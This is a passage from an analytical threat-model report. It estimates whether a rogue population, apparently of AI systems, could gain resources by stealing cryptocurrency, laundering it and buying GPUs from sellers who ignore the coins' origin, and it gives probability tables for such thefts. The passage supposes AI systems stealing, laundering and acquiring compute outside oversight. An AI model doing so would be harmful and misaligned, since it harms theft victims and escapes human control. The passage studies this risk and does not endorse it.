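If a haul contains no stablecoins, only bitcoin and ether, and companies freeze 3% of it, a theft of about $215 million reaches $150 million. With Binance's frozen share, it takes $379 million. A $100 million theft still falls short, with $70 million left. The two largest thefts still yield the same cash after two years, because the brokers were already limiting it.

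**Sellers who accept traced funds.** The population could pay these sellers for chips in stolen coins, without brokers. Even at the low case's prices and with 60% of the value lost to discounts, it would have $198 million to spend from the $1.5 billion theft, or $711 million from the $6.3 billion theft. It could spend the money from the first week, so it would reach the limit on useful spending almost immediately. To cross the flow threshold, it would need sellers with about 9,300 H100s who don't mind where the coins came from. North Korea's stablecoin deals suggest that such sellers exist for weapons and metals, but there is no comparable evidence for large amounts of computing.

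### The chance of the theft itself

All these results assume that the theft has happened. The chance of at least one such theft by a rogue population in a given year is roughly:

chance per year = 1 − e^(−r × s)

Here r is the yearly number of thefts by anyone of at least a given size, and s is the share of them that a rogue population carries out. When r × s is small, it almost exactly equals the chance that the population carries out at least one such theft in a year.

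The earlier ranking implies about 1.5 thefts a year of at least $285 million, 0.4 a year roughly as large as Bybit's or larger, and 0.2 a year as large as Binance's. Extending the Pareto curve to smaller thefts suggests about five a year above $100 million. The rates for the largest thefts may be too high, because they are based on a recent cluster. When Fortune (2025) compared Bybit with earlier thefts, the largest it listed were Ronin and Poly Network, at a little over $600 million each.

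The share s is a guess, because its observed value so far is zero. The table therefore uses four values, each chosen on the assumption that such a population already exists.

| Theft of at least | Assumed yearly rate | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| $285 million | 1.5 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 26% |
| $1.5 billion | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
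| $6.3 billion | 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count the largest thefts several times. The second row is the most useful for the stock threshold, because a $285 million theft leaves $164 million in the middle case. With a share of 5%, the population has a 7.2% chance of such a theft in a year. It then has to survive 5.7 months to collect $150 million, so its chance of collecting that much is 5.4% at a 5% monthly risk of destruction and 2% at a 20% risk. With a share of 0.1%, the chance is about 0.1% even at the lower risk. The share has a wider range of plausible values than anything else in the calculation.

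### Errors that distort these estimates

A theft's headline value is the easiest figure to find, but also the most misleading. In the middle case for Binance, the population has only $64 million after three months, about 1% of the $6.3 billion headline value. Dividing the full $6.3 billion by $20 million a month would suggest that the theft could pay for 26 years of spending at the flow threshold.

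A related mistake is to count money in an early stage of laundering as cash. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported in April that about $175 million from KelpDAO had gone into two new wallets and was moving through services such as THORChain. Although that is more than $150 million, the thieves could not yet spend it. COIN360 cites CertiK's claim that thieves laundered 86% of the funds in "one major case" within a month. This is probably Bybit, since Digital Money Box's *Bybit* quotes Zhou saying 27 days after the theft that the thieves had converted 86.29% of the ether into bitcoin. In the middle case of the $1.5 billion theft, the table's assumptions give a population nothing after one month. Using 86% as the share laundered would give it $854 million.

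Estimates of how much has "gone dark", meaning investigators have lost track of it, are no better. Zhou put that share of the Bybit money at 20% on 4 March 2025 and at 7.59% on 20 March. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* later put it at over 60%. The thieves can't have reversed the laundering between the two March dates, so at least one of the March figures was wrong or used a different definition.

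Adding overlapping sums can overstate how much the thieves laundered or lost. Radar Digital reports that the Binance thieves moved 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, between 17 and 20 November, but converted only about 39,000 of it into bitcoin through THORChain. Adding each new transfer to a running total would soon give a laundered sum larger than the theft. Similarly, the $1.2 billion that US courts allowed the government to seize or restrain largely overlaps with the $1.1 billion in its forfeiture action. An official quoted by the US Department of Justice calls them "these same assets". Adding both to the $2.85 billion already frozen would give $5.15 billion, or 82% of the haul, when the thieves had actually lost 45%.

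Counting the $2.85 billion in frozen money as returned would greatly exaggerate what Binance has recovered, which SomaXBT, an independent investigator, puts at about $32 million, or 0.5%. Radar Digital notes that even this money, which Arbitrum's Security Council moved, stays locked until the network's members vote to release it. But using 0.5% as the frozen share would overstate the coins left to the thieves by about 80%.

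Finally, the size of the largest theft is a poor predictor of the size of the next one. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reports that two April attacks brought in $577 million but made up only 3% of the incidents in the first four months of the year. That leaves about $182 million for roughly 65 other thefts, or $2.8 million each on average. With the middle values for a small theft, a population would keep $1.6 million from a theft of that size and would need more than 90 of them to reach $150 million.
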